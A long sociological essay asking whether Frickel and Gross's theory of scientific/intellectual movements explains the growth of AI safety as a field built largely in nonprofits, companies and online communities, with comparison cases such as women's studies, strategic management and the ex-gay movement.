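# Whether the theory of scientific movements fits AI safety, a field built largely outside universities

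## The theory of scientific movements and the field it is asked to explain

In 2005 two American sociologists, Scott Frickel and Neil Gross, proposed a general theory of how new schools of thought, subfields and disciplines come into being. They called the groups behind such changes scientific/intellectual movements, or SIMs, and argued that they work like social movements in important ways. AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. In about twenty-five years it has grown from a handful of people, few of them with university posts, into a field with its own institutes, funders and company departments. This looks like the kind of change the theory is meant to explain, but Frickel and Gross worked mostly from cases inside academic disciplines, and AI safety grew up largely in nonprofits,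 companies and online communities.

### The problem Frickel and Gross set out to solve

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) complained that their fellow sociologists of ideas had produced many case studies of disciplines, theory groups and intellectual bandwagons, but had been slow to explain in general why such formations arise. So they asked under what social conditions a movement is most likely to emerge, gain followers, win prestige and reach some institutional stability. Their article is still a standard reference. The University of Arizona's *Science Knowledge Innovation Reading List 2026* (2026) lists it alongside Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*.

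To answer the question, they combined the sociology of ideas and the social studies of science with research on social movements, which supplied most of their concepts. Early theorists of protest treated protesters as irrational, alienated people who shared a grievance. Resource mobilization theorists replied that grievances alone cannot explain a movement, because aggrieved people can act only once they have staff, money and contacts. *Resources that Help Sustain Environmental Volunteer Activist Leaders* summarizes this shift. Other scholars added political opportunities, the moments when a power structure is changing or under challenge, and mobilizing structures, the formal and informal groups through which people act together. Both terms appear in *Conceptualizing Community Mobilization for HIV Prevention*. The idea of framing came from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who used "frame"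 to mean a person's definition of their situation. David Snow and three colleagues applied it to social movements in 1986, as *Case study analysis of end of life care development* recounts.

Frickel and Gross applied these concepts to science. Political opportunity became an "intellectual opportunity structure", meaning the jobs, money, prestige, publication outlets and organisations open to a movement at a given time. Protesters' grievances became scholars' complaints about the state of their field.

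According to *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, they also followed the "strong programme" in the sociology of science. Its adherents explain the acceptance of an idea, whether correct or mistaken, by social processes and never by its truth. On this approach, whether advanced AI is dangerous plays no part in explaining the rise of AI safety.

### What counts as a movement

The essay *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* quotes the article's shortest definition of SIMs, "collective efforts to pursue research programs or projects for thought" against "resistance from others in the scientific or intellectual community". In a 2014 interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, Muehlhauser condensed the fuller account into six features, largely in the article's own words.

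A SIM has a more or less coherent programme for intellectual change, which its core members consciously pursue. They can disagree about the programme's content and still be a movement.

A scientific/intellectual movement (SIM) recommends practices that are contentious by the standards of some field. Where nobody resists a practice, people can adopt it without a movement. Whether it is contentious depends on the field as much as on the practice itself. *V. M. Bekhterev in Russian Child Science, 1900s–1920s* (Byford, 2016) compares two men who wanted to reform Russian psychology. Aleksandr Nechaev promoted laboratory experiments when psychology belonged to philosophy departments, where this was a radical step. Vladimir Bekhterev was a neurologist, and his predecessors in medicine had long since made experiments ordinary. Bekhterev had a movement too, but it counted as one because he wanted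 to rebuild psychology as a whole. Anyone who calls a group a SIM therefore has to say which field it is contentious in.

Power, attention and money are unevenly spread within any field. SIMs are political in the sense that a programme for changing a field's ideas is also an attempt to change who has these resources. The members need not want to take over the whole field.

Participants in a SIM act collectively and with some organisation. A lone dissenter is therefore not a SIM, however good their work, and neither are many dissenters who don't know of each other.

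A SIM also has a finite life, which can end through success as well as failure. Veigl, Vasilyeva and Müller (2025), in *Scientific-intellectual movements in the post-truth age*, quote the relevant passage, in which a movement often begins when someone announces a bold new programme, and it ends either by disappearing or by settling into a school of thought, a subfield or a discipline. Frickel and Gross drew on studies of movements that succeeded, such as T. H. Morgan's fruit-fly genetics, and of movements that failed, such as "psychologism", an attempt in early twentieth-century Germany to ground philosophy in psychology.

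Finally, SIMs differ in their aims. Some take up a neglected topic, some bring a new theory to a familiar one, some promote a method, and some try to redraw the borders between fields.

### The four propositions

Frickel and Gross offered four propositions about such movements, each qualified by "other things being equal". The first concerns how a movement starts, and the other three concern whether it succeeds.

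**Proposition 1** is that a SIM "is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectual actors harbor complaints" about what they take to be "the central intellectual tendencies of the day". Breaking with a field's mainstream is risky, and Frickel and Gross doubted that anyone would do it for career advantage alone, without real irritation at how things stand. Established scholars can take the risk most easily because they already have freedom and resources, and well-connected younger scholars come close behind. The standard example is Harold Garfinkel, who broke with Talcott Parsons, the dominant American social theorist of the mid-twentieth century. Parsons explained social order largely by the norms and values that people absorb, whereas Garfinkel studied how people produce that order themselves, moment by moment, an approach that became a movement called ethnomethodology. Healy (2011),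 in *Harold Garfinkel*, describes the essays in Garfinkel's best-known book as a thorough critique of the Parsonian approach.

New people can also bring a complaint into a field. When women and African American scholars entered urban studies in the 1960s, they found that the prevailing wisdom did not match their experience.

**Proposition 2: access to resources.** Movements "are more likely to be successful when structural conditions provide access to key resources". These are the resources of the intellectual opportunity structure, and *R5* singles out money and chances to publish as the two fundamental ones. In evolutionary biology, for example, a group of researchers has since about 2010 promoted an "Extended Evolutionary Synthesis", which would give organisms and their environments a larger part in explaining evolution than the gene-centred mainstream does. Some leading proponents won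 a $7.5 million grant from the John Templeton Foundation, a private philanthropy interested in what science and religion have in common. Veigl and colleagues found that the money made the movement much more visible and paid for coordinated research on its main claims. It also gave opponents something to attack, because the foundation had earlier supported researchers who became prominent advocates of Intelligent Design. Evidently a grant can damage a movement's credibility even as it provides resources, and the proposition as worded doesn't cover that damage.

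**Proposition 3** is that "the greater a SIM's access to various micromobilization contexts", the more likely it is to succeed. A micromobilization context is a local setting where members have sustained contact with possible recruits, such as a laboratory, a conference, a research retreat or a graduate programme. A member with an influential position in one can persuade colleagues and students in person.

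Frickel (2004) described a case of this in *Chemical Consequences*, published the year before the theory appeared. In the late 1960s a small group of geneticists became alarmed that everyday chemicals might be damaging human genes, and early in 1969 they helped to create the Environmental Mutagen Society. It had 87 members that June and 452 a year later, and its first scientific meeting drew 268 people. By 1976 the scientists were running annual conferences, as well as workshops for researchers and graduate students, and the new field of genetic toxicology was established. This growth fits the proposition, but in a review of the book, also titled *Chemical consequences*, Allen credits new money, new laboratories, environmental activism and government interest with helping the founders. Because the workshops and the money arrived in the same few years, this single case cannot show how far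 the field would have got with only one of them.

**Proposition 4: framing.** The success of a SIM "is contingent upon the work done by movement participants" to present their ideas so that these "resonate with the concerns of those who inhabit an intellectual field or fields". Frickel and Gross had four kinds of work in mind:

- appealing to the sort of intellectual that people take themselves to be
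- settling what the movement's own defining ideas are
- telling a history of the movement, with founders and forerunners
- marking it off from its competitors

The evolutionary biologists did a lot of the historical kind. Veigl and colleagues interviewed 14 of them, all tenured professors, and heard much the same story throughout. They said the Extended Synthesis belongs to a very old tradition that the newer gene-centred orthodoxy interrupted. They named forerunners such as Conrad Waddington, who studied how environments affect development, and said his contemporaries explained his results away. Such a story suits an audience that distrusts new movements. It did not persuade the movement's strongest opponents, who wrote to the Royal Society to object to a meeting on the subject and reportedly compared holding it to giving homeopaths a platform.

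*Mechanisms and intellectual movements* concludes that "general theory" promises too much, and that Frickel and Gross's four propositions are generalisations about conditions that help or hinder intellectual movements. This seems right. The propositions work best as a list of conditions to examine, because they come without weights or thresholds and so can't be used to predict what will happen to a movement with plenty of money but clumsy framing, or to one with eloquent leaders but no jobs to offer.

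### AI safety in outline

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the field's oldest organisation, the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. It was then called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its first purpose was to build advanced AI. Yudkowsky soon decided that making such a system safe was the harder and more urgent problem. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which gave the subject a university base until Oxford closed the institute in 2024.

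Yudkowsky launched the forum LessWrong in 2009. Its readers formed the core of the rationalist community, a network concerned with reasoning well and, from early on, with the risks of advanced AI. Many were also part of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that seeks to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Effective altruist donors paid for much of the growth of AI safety. The largest, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

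Companies came next, with DeepMind and OpenAI building up safety teams during the 2010s. In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic with safety as its declared purpose. All three companies also build the kind of system that safety researchers worry about. Universities were involved too; for instance, the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a centre at Berkeley in 2016. Governments were the last to get involved. Britain announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and the United States followed at once, though both governments dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025.

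### The 2014 interview

People in AI safety noticed the theory early. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, interviewed Frickel about it in 2014. Neither mentioned AI in the published interview, but MIRI was trying to start a research field, so an account of how fields form was obviously useful to it.

Frickel told Muehlhauser that in the nine years since the article, other scholars had mostly added to the theory and had seldom challenged it. Two of the additions bear on a field outside universities. Mikaila Arthur had studied how outside social movements help change the academy, and Tom Waidzunas had applied the idea of an intellectual opportunity structure to experts working outside the academy. John Parker and Ed Hackett had added emotions, which the original article left out. The theory may have drawn few challenges because it is strong, or equally because such a broad framework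 is easier to extend than to test. Frickel said that he and Gross had kept the terrain "intentionally quite broad".

Frickel was then asked who, apart from other sociologists, would apply this kind of research to real problems. He replied that if the theory was taken as a recipe for building and sustaining collective action among experts, the "product" was "still under development". He supposed that the most obvious market would be academic experts who want to change the direction of research in their field.

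He thought the theory might help scientists by correcting the comfortable belief that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, a good idea is necessary but not enough, and the ideas that win are those whose champions build alliances and organise support. This is milder than the strong programme, since it allows the quality of ideas to play some part in the outcome. His example was climate change. He said that those who deny it were the first to see the need to organise and had blocked policy by doing so, while scientists with good data and a good theory had to learn to organise in response.

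When asked what research he would like to see next, Frickel said he wanted comparisons across disciplines and countries, because researchers can learn little about wider forces from case studies alone. He also hoped to learn whether intellectual movements come in waves, as protests do.

### The question of fit

Whether the theory fits AI safety is a separate question for each of three uses of the theory.

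Description is the least demanding task. It requires that AI safety meet the definition and show the six features, several of which are easy to find, including organisations, a programme of sorts and plenty of resistance. It is harder to name the field in which AI safety is contentious, which could be academic computer science or the AI industry. A proposal that meets resistance in one may be routine in the other, as experiments were for Nechaev and Bekhterev. It is also unclear whether a nonprofit that wants AI development to stop and a safety team inside a company developing AI belong to the same movement.

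To explain AI safety, the theory's four propositions would have to account for when the field emerged and why it grew. Applying them first requires identifying the field's equivalents of university departments, graduate programmes and discontented eminent professors. The propositions would also have to explain the field better than a simple rival account, in which AI systems became far more capable and people started to worry about them. On that account, the subject would have attracted money and recruits even if its early advocates had organised badly.

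Advice is the most demanding use of the theory, and the one that would have mattered most to MIRI. Someone who wants to build a field needs to know that access to recruits or better framing causes success, and that it would do so for people in their own position. MIRI was not in the position of Frickel's academic expert. Frickel and Gross also define success as followers, prestige and institutional stability, but AI safety could gain all of these and still fail to prevent the harm it exists to prevent.

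## The theory's own text: which parts depend on universities

Frickel and Gross worded their definition and four propositions broadly, without mentioning universities. Universities appear in the explanations, where Frickel and Gross describe what counts as a resource and where recruits come from. Anyone applying the theory to AI safety has to decide how to treat those passages.

### Clauses that would hold anywhere

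The definition of a SIM doesn't require a degree or a faculty post, but it does require resistance, which AI safety certainly met. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which takes the safety researchers' side, says the field began outside academia because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptical. If so, the hostility that qualifies AI safety as a SIM also kept it away from the posts and students that, in Frickel and Gross's account, help a SIM succeed.

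The six features are just as broad. A SIM challenges expectations within an "intellectual domain", and company researchers can belong to one as easily as professors can. The "high-status intellectual actors" of Proposition 1 needn't be academics, and the audience for framing in Proposition 4 can include engineers as well as scholars.

One of the theory's background assumptions, that industry influences a field from outside, fits AI safety less well. Frickel and Gross allowed that forces outside science affect a SIM, and *R5* lists religion, the state, social movements and industry among them. They also insisted, in a line that *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* quotes, that "the precise mechanisms whereby a field's external environment shapes a SIM must be specified". But many AI safety researchers work for AI companies. Before anyone can specify how the external environment shapes AI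 safety, they have to decide where the field ends and that environment begins.

### Where the university comes in

The explanation of Proposition 2 is full of universities. In *R5*'s paraphrase, Frickel and Gross make these claims about jobs and organisations:

- Jobs for a movement's members are mostly at universities, so its prospects depend on how higher education is doing.
- Members eventually need to occupy secure academic posts for the movement to succeed.
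- The department is a key unit that reproduces a movement's identity and culture.
- Scholars in lower-status posts matter too, because they do the routine research, organise conferences and edit publications.

Among the recruiting grounds of Proposition 3, they single out departments and laboratories with links to graduate programmes.

These claims differ greatly in strength. The claim that jobs are mostly at universities describes intellectual life around 2005, and it could stop being true without undermining the theory. The claim about secure academic posts states a condition of success, so a movement that succeeded without them would be a counterexample. The claim about departments could be either a description or a condition. *R5*, written in 2023, asks in passing whether departments are still that important.

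When Muehlhauser interviewed him, Frickel was comfortable with extending the theory beyond the academy, but the research he wanted to see was still about academic life, such as whether some kinds of academic institution nurture SIMs better than others. One of the extensions he welcomed was Tom Waidzunas's *Intellectual Opportunity Structures and Science-Targeted Activism* (2013), which adapts the idea of opportunity structures to social movements that try to influence a science. This only partly fits AI safety, because Waidzunas was concerned with activists who want to sway research institutions, whereas people in AI safety also set up and staff their own.

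### The defenders' move

A defender of the theory can reply that Frickel and Gross listed universities, departments and journals only because the resources happened to be there. On this reading, the theory depends on what each of them does for a movement, so it still applies if something else does the same job. The table lists the obvious replacements.

| Academic part | What it does for a movement | Substitute in AI safety | What the substitute does not do |
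|---|---|---|---|
| Tenured faculty post | Pays members and lets them dissent safely | Grant-funded nonprofit post, or company post | Protect members from the donor or employer |
| Doctoral programme | Gives members years of contact with recruits, who leave with a degree | Training fellowship or student group | Give recruits a qualification that strangers accept |
| Department | Reproduces the movement's identity and culture | Nonprofit institute or company safety team | Outlast the interest of a donor or manager |
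| Journal or refereed conference | Circulates work and confers prestige | Preprint or online forum | Supply a verdict from outside the movement |
| University laboratory | Supplies equipment and data | Company computers and unreleased models | Let members work without the company's permission |

The replacement works best for equipment. Muehlhauser's summary of Proposition 2 includes "access to rare equipment or data" among the key resources, and in AI the rare equipment belongs to companies. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, told the outlet that academic computer science "is not structured to support that". A company post therefore offers better access to equipment than a faculty post,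 though some company employees reported having little more access than academics do.

Training fellowships also do much of what Proposition 3 requires. The best known is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs people early in their careers with mentors. Its applications rose about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Recruitment also starts earlier. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* opens with an undergraduate who joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and finds the online forums. A mentor or a reading group provides the sustained contact that Frickel and Gross had in mind. Such contact can also recruit people for work other than research. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht complains that MATS has begun to steer young talent into building a popular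 movement.

Besides bringing people together, a doctorate can restrict who gets hired. *The Market Model and Growth and Decline of Academic Fields* (Brint et al., 2012) describes a conventional account in which academic fields grow partly through "credential-based occupational closure", where people with a certain qualification reserve a kind of work for others who have it. A department that will hire only people with a doctorate in its subject creates a permanent demand for those doctorates. A fellowship creates no such demand, and its value depends on how much an employer happens to know about it. The lack of closure probably helped AI safety to start, since closure would have kept out Eliezer Yudkowsky, who taught himself. But it may also make the field easier to dissolve, because no employer has to go on hiring safety researchers.

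Preprints and forums do only part of what a journal does. They circulate work faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years elsewhere. But a journal also gives a scholar prestige among people who have never met them, because strangers have judged the work. Approval from forum members who already share the author's worries can't give as much prestige, however carefully they read.

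Like a university department, a safety institute or company team can pass on a culture. It is less clear that such a group will last, but universities also shut groups down, as Oxford did with the Future of Humanity Institute.

### What tenure does that a company contract does not

The loss of tenure is more serious, because Frickel and Gross's account of how movements start depends on who can safely dissent. Established scholars at universities can do so largely because they have tenure.

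The classic account of what tenure is for is the *1940 Statement of Principles* from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP). It describes tenure as a means to "freedom of teaching and research and of extramural activities", and to enough economic security to attract able people. The extramural part matters here because it lets tenured professors tell a newspaper that their whole department is wrong and keep their jobs.

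Some evidence suggests that tenure changes what people work on. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Tenure and research trajectories*, followed more than 12,000 American researchers in 15 disciplines. Publication rates typically climbed until just before tenure. Afterwards researchers turned increasingly to novel, high-risk work, and fewer of their papers became highly cited. This is roughly what one would expect if tenure lets people take risks. But the study supports the argument about dissent only indirectly, because choosing an unusual research topic is different from attacking one's employer.

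A job at a company provides the money but not the freedom. According to Transformer, the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, so companies can easily make the work attractive. But a company can stop its researchers from publishing, and a former OpenAI employee told the outlet that people avoid projects they don't expect to get cleared. A company can also dismiss its researchers, as OpenAI did with three safety researchers in October 2026 for an alleged breach of trust, which they deny.

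Comparing company staff only with full professors would be unfair, because doctoral students and junior faculty don't have tenure either, and many depend on the goodwill of a single supervisor. But universities, unlike companies, have senior people who are hard to remove and who can shelter junior dissenters. AI safety has a few such people, including Stuart Russell at Berkeley.

The defender's best reply is that safety researchers can leave their employers. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started a rival. The founder of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, came from a leading AI company, as did several of its researchers. When other employers are hiring, a dissenter needs less protection from any one of them. But unlike a tenured professor, who can dissent and keep a laboratory, a researcher who leaves a company loses access to its unreleased models and internal evidence, which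 may be what the disagreement was about.

Nonprofit jobs have a different weakness. Staff can criticise companies freely, but they depend on donors because American federal agencies have little interest in funding this work. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving alone had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with advanced AI. A researcher who thought this donor's priorities were badly wrong would have few other places to apply. However, Transformer published a long criticism of the field even though Coefficient Giving is its main funder, so this funding evidently doesn't always prevent criticism.

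### When the employer is also the opponent

Harold Garfinkel attacked Talcott Parsons's sociology while working at the University of California, Los Angeles. Parsons, who was at Harvard, had great influence over the discipline, but Garfinkel's salary came from his own university.

A safety researcher at an AI company can be in a much odder position. The company is the researcher's employer and the patron that pays for the computing. If the researcher thinks companies are building powerful systems too quickly, it is also one of the parties the researcher is complaining about.

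Frickel and Gross allowed for this problem. By *R5*'s account, they defined the opportunity structure as the resources available to a SIM relative to its autonomy from those resources. A movement with ample resources can therefore still be badly placed. But they gave no way to weigh resources against autonomy. A job at an AI company gives a movement more resources and less autonomy, while Proposition 2 as worded concerns only access to resources. The theory therefore implies that company jobs made AI safety either more or less likely to succeed, depending on which part of it one stresses.

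Company leaders warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, then offer their own safety research as a reason why they, and not somebody worse, should build it first. Transformer calls this "safety-washing". If this description is fair, good work by a safety team helps the company continue the work that worries the team. Academic movements rarely face this problem, and Garfinkel's essays, for example, did not make Parsons more popular.

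Patrons can also influence which problems people study. Many young safety researchers work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest misguided and blamed "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Hendrycks is hardly neutral, since his own organisation works in the same small field. Universities are subject to similar influences. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academic researchers who wrote about the fashion in 2024, attributed its appeal on campus to students needing advisors, funders needing grant recipients, and free pizza. The influence of patrons on topics is therefore a difference of degree, but an employer who is also the opponent is harder to find in a university.

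### Success without the discipline

In an ordinary discipline, a movement can't grow much without persuading outsiders, because they sit on the hiring committees, referee the papers and decide what graduate students have to learn. Growth is therefore decent evidence of acceptance, and Frickel and Gross could reasonably treat followers, prestige and stability as parts of the same success.

A movement with its own jobs and outlets can grow without persuading sceptics. If a donor who already agrees with AI safety pays for ten new posts, the field gains ten researchers even if no sceptic has changed their mind. The field's size is therefore a poor measure of whether it has persuaded other computer scientists.

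Papers at mainstream conferences are better evidence, since outsiders help referee them. AI safety never completely left these venues. According to *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021), the field then had no independent conference but held regular workshops and panels at the large AI meetings. Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences, three of which specialised in safety or ethics. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety and another 609 as about both safety and ethics, together about 3% of the total.

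Referees accept safety papers, but they may not accept the complaint behind them. A referee may think that a paper on interpretability is excellent engineering and that talk of human extinction is nonsense. Some of the papers may also have no connection with the movement. Roytburg and Miller selected them using keywords and a language model, and many engineers study robustness without worrying about extinction.

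In the same study, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. This figure can't show how isolated safety researchers are from the rest of computer science, because Roytburg and Miller included only papers from those two camps, and the ethics camp, which studies present harms such as biased systems, is itself a critic of mainstream AI.

Meanwhile, AI safety has had successes that don't require the discipline. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a fierce critique, accuses the field of not treating anti-Black racism as serious enough to address. Yet it credits the field's ideas about catastrophic harm with shaping the safety frameworks that leading AI companies publish. This is useful evidence because an opponent has little reason to flatter the field. Frickel and Gross's measures don't obviously capture this kind of influence, since a company can adopt a movement's vocabulary without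 founding a subfield, hiring a professor, or perhaps even accepting the movement's ideas.

It seems better to split success into three outcomes. Stability means that the posts and organisations last. Acceptance means that people with no stake in the movement come to think it is right. Influence means that companies or governments act differently because of it. AI safety could have any one of these without the others. According to *R5*, Frickel and Gross left the outcomes between total success and total failure for further research.

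Acceptance is the hardest to measure when the movement pays for so much of its own field. One could look at departments that hire safety researchers out of their ordinary budgets, or at former sceptics who have publicly changed their minds. *AI Risk Skepticism* suggests, for a different purpose, juries of scientists from outside AI whose only job would be to weigh the evidence for a particular claim. Their verdicts would be a fairer test than the movement's growth or the opinion of the discipline that the movement criticises.

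### How far the theory can stretch

With enough substitutions, the theory easily covers AI safety, but that ease is a problem. If any paid work counts as a secure post, any website as a journal and any regular meeting as a micromobilization context, every movement that has lasted will have had resources and access to recruits, because people who work on something for years need an income and have to meet somewhere. No case could then count against Propositions 2 and 3, so they would explain nothing.

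The way to avoid this is to decide beforehand what each academic part does, and to accept a substitute only if it does the same thing. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* supports this approach by citing the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that underlying processes explain more than the general conditions that cases share. For example, two movements may both have "jobs" that work quite differently.

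Under this stricter rule, Proposition 3 still fits AI safety quite well, because fellowships and student groups bring members and recruits together. Proposition 2 fits for money, equipment and places to publish, but not for the protection of dissent or the prestige that comes from an outsider's judgment.

The stricter rule also yields testable predictions. If tenure matters as much as the argument above suggests, safety researchers at companies should publicly criticise their employers less than tenured professors with the same opinions do. If an outsider's verdict matters, ideas that appear only on forums should win over fewer sceptics than equally good ideas in refereed venues.

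The claim about secure academic posts gives the sharpest test of the theory. Taken literally, it implies that AI safety must eventually move into universities or fail to become established. There are signs that it is moving. David Krueger, an AI professor at Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", whereas Saphra now calls it a "super, super hot topic" and says that academia has no shortage of students for it. Both the literal reading and a simpler explanation, that AI became too capable to ignore, predict this change. We could tell the two explanations apart only if a safety field flourished for decades with hardly any academic posts, or withered for lack of them.

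## Case studies of movements led, funded or pressed from outside the academy

Other movements fit the theory awkwardly before AI safety did. Since 2005, scholars have applied it, or something close to it, to activists who created university disciplines, a religious movement that wanted psychologists' approval, and scientists who used foundation money to change the rules of research. The scholars usually had to alter part of the theory to fit their cases.

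### Outsiders who founded disciplines

Proposition 1 links the start of a movement to discontented people of high status. Arthur (2009), in *Thinking Outside the Master's House*, argued that many new disciplines come instead from political and intellectual outsiders, who act together and have to fight for what they get. Arthur called these "new knowledge movements", a concept that combines Frickel and Gross's theory with "new social movement" theory, which deals with movements organised around identity and culture more than wages or class.

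Arthur drew evidence from two American disciplines, women's studies and Asian American studies, using secondary sources and the texts of scholar-activists to reconstruct how each emerged. Both had clear political origins. In 1968 and 1969, students at San Francisco State College went on strike for months to demand, among other things, a school of ethnic studies. In his interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel noted that universities began creating degrees in women's studies, African American studies and Chicano studies in the 1970s. He described the protests of that period as a wave in which the civil rights movement built networks and opened opportunities that other movements could use.

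Frickel and Gross wrote only that discontented elites make a movement "more likely", and they knew that newcomers can bring complaints into a field, as happened in urban studies. But those newcomers entered a field that already existed. In Proposition 1, eminence makes the risks of dissent bearable. Nobody could have high status in women's studies before the field existed, so something else had to make those risks bearable. In Arthur's cases a large political movement presumably did so, by supplying recruits and putting pressure on administrators. Both disciplines survived, so the study can't show how often outsiders try to found a discipline and fail.

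The early history of AI safety looks more like this than like Harold Garfinkel's break with Talcott Parsons. Neither Eliezer Yudkowsky nor Nick Bostrom had any standing in computer science. Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist, opened his Berkeley centre sixteen years after MIRI began. Proposition 1 therefore describes how AI safety became respectable better than how it started.

AI safety only partly resembles women's studies and Asian American studies. The founders of those fields could say that universities had left out people like them, and that this had distorted what universities taught. Being outsiders was part of their argument, whereas for the founders of AI safety it was mostly a handicap. Arthur expected the framework to be most useful for disciplines that people connect with deeply held identities or belief systems. If AI safety fits that description, it is because of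 belief rather than identity. The student activists also had a mass movement behind them, which could occupy university offices. AI safety had a few rich donors, who could fund an institute but couldn't put that kind of pressure on a university.

Other new fields seek acceptance from established scholars instead of fighting them. In *New Academic Fields as Admittance-Seeking Social Movements* (2008), Donald Hambrick and Ming-Jer Chen examined strategic management, the study of how firms choose a direction and compete. It began as "business policy", a course that business schools taught near the end of a degree, and had little prestige as a research subject. Its promoters held a founding conference in Pittsburgh in 1977, started a journal in 1980 and formed an international society soon afterwards. Hambrick and Chen argued that such a field has to ask for admission because established scholars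 control the posts and the journals. Its members have to show how it differs from neighbouring fields, gather people and resources, and earn legitimacy by standards that those fields already respect.

Hambrick and Chen's account takes much of the conflict out of the theory. Frickel and Gross made resistance part of the definition of a SIM, but people who seek admission try not to provoke it. Hambrick and Chen were writing about a successful movement in their own field, and insiders may well play down old quarrels.

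Still, the strategy of seeking admission to an established field is familiar in AI safety. A researcher might send a paper on robustness to a machine-learning conference and leave human extinction out of the introduction. Reviewers can accept such a paper without accepting the worry behind it. Strategic management didn't have this problem, because its scholars mainly wanted their colleagues to treat strategy as a serious subject, and a colleague who accepted their papers had more or less done so.

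### Seeking a science's approval

In *Intellectual Opportunity Structures and Science-Targeted Activism*, Tom Waidzunas studies the American ex-gay movement, which wanted to change the prevailing view in a scientific field where it had very little standing. The movement's members hold that gay people can change their sexual orientation, often with religious help. Waidzunas interviewed the people making the main claims on the subject, observed conferences, and analysed the content of news coverage, scientific papers and activist literature.

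The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a disorder in 1973. After that, gay-affirmative policies in the mental health professions increasingly blocked research that treated it as one. Yet Waidzunas found that the ex-gay movement later had limited success by blending theological premises with scientific methods. This became possible when psychologists formally acknowledged religious diversity. The American Psychological Association then adopted some of the movement's ideas, but maintained that therapy cannot change sexual orientation, a term it had newly defined.

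In the ex-gay case, the decisive opportunity was a professional body's policy on religion, which provided no jobs or grants. Waidzunas therefore widened the concept of an intellectual opportunity structure to cover anything that helps or hinders a movement trying to influence an institution that produces knowledge. This version fits AI safety better than the original because a company's publication policy for its researchers, or a government's decision to test advanced models, can matter as much to the field as a new professorship.

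The ex-gay movement's gains didn't last. In 2003 the eminent psychiatrist Robert Spitzer published a study of 200 people who reported that their orientation had changed, but in 2012 he reassessed it and apologised. The American Psychological Association issued a further resolution in 2021. *Specter of Female Masculinity* (2024), a history of women in the movement, notes that the association regards attempts to change orientation as dangerous.

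The obvious explanation for the ex-gay movement's failure is that its therapy doesn't work. A sociologist who follows the strong programme has to leave that explanation out. Social conditions alone would make the defeat rather puzzling, because the movement had organisations, conferences and, for a while, a famous ally. The same problem applies to AI safety, whose success or failure probably depends partly on whether AI systems turn out to behave dangerously.

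### What movements do when scientists refuse

A later study, *Unsettling Science* (Maresca, 2023), followed both sides of the same dispute over about sixty years. It asked how activists use science to persuade non-scientists such as legislators, judges and journalists. The study distinguishes "mainstream scientific resources" from alternative ones. Mainstream resources are the experts, publications and statements that universities, academic journals and major professional associations recognise. Activists who can't get mainstream resources rarely give up on science. They turn to experts whom their own disciplines have marginalised, or set up their own journals, associations and think tanks.

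Therapists sympathetic to the ex-gay movement quickly built a professional association. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Alliance for Therapeutic Choice and Scientific Integrity Timeline*, they founded the National Association for Psychoanalytic Research and Therapy of Homosexuality (NARTH) in March 1992. Its 23-member organising committee met that December, and its first annual conference followed in May. By 1997 NARTH was submitting a brief to the Supreme Court of Hawaii against same-sex marriage. A judge unfamiliar with the dispute would have seen a professional association with a scientific-sounding name.

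Maresca argues that lay people often can't tell the difference between the two kinds of resource, or don't care. An audience that already distrusts the scientific establishment may find them equally persuasive. Maresca also uses the labels without judging who is right, since scientific opinion can reverse. Psychologists and psychiatrists pioneered modern conversion therapy in the early twentieth century, so each side in this dispute has both had and lacked the support of official science at different times.

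AI safety developed in a structurally similar way, though this implies nothing about whether its claims are true. Its advocates could use their own institutes and forums to make their case to donors and officials without the approval of computer scientists. Unlike the ex-gay movement, AI safety then gained many mainstream resources, including professors and papers at the leading conferences, while keeping its alternative ones. A policymaker who receives a report from a safety nonprofit may now have no easy way to tell whether most computer scientists would endorse it.

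How experts divide between the two sides can matter a great deal in such disputes. Maresca describes Stambolis-Ruhstorfer's comparison of the same-sex marriage debates in France and the United States. American opponents struggled to find experts to speak for them, whereas French experts were more evenly split, and supporters had a harder time making their case there. AI safety is closer to the French case because eminent computer scientists disagree about whether advanced AI could escape human control, so both sides can find a professor to testify at a hearing.

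Maresca's review also covers American veterans of the Gulf War, many of whom had symptoms their doctors could not diagnose. They suspected chemical exposure during the war and wanted an official diagnosis, partly so the government would pay for their care. But the government kept tight control of the wartime records, and scientists, lacking data, tended to conclude that they couldn't establish the cause.

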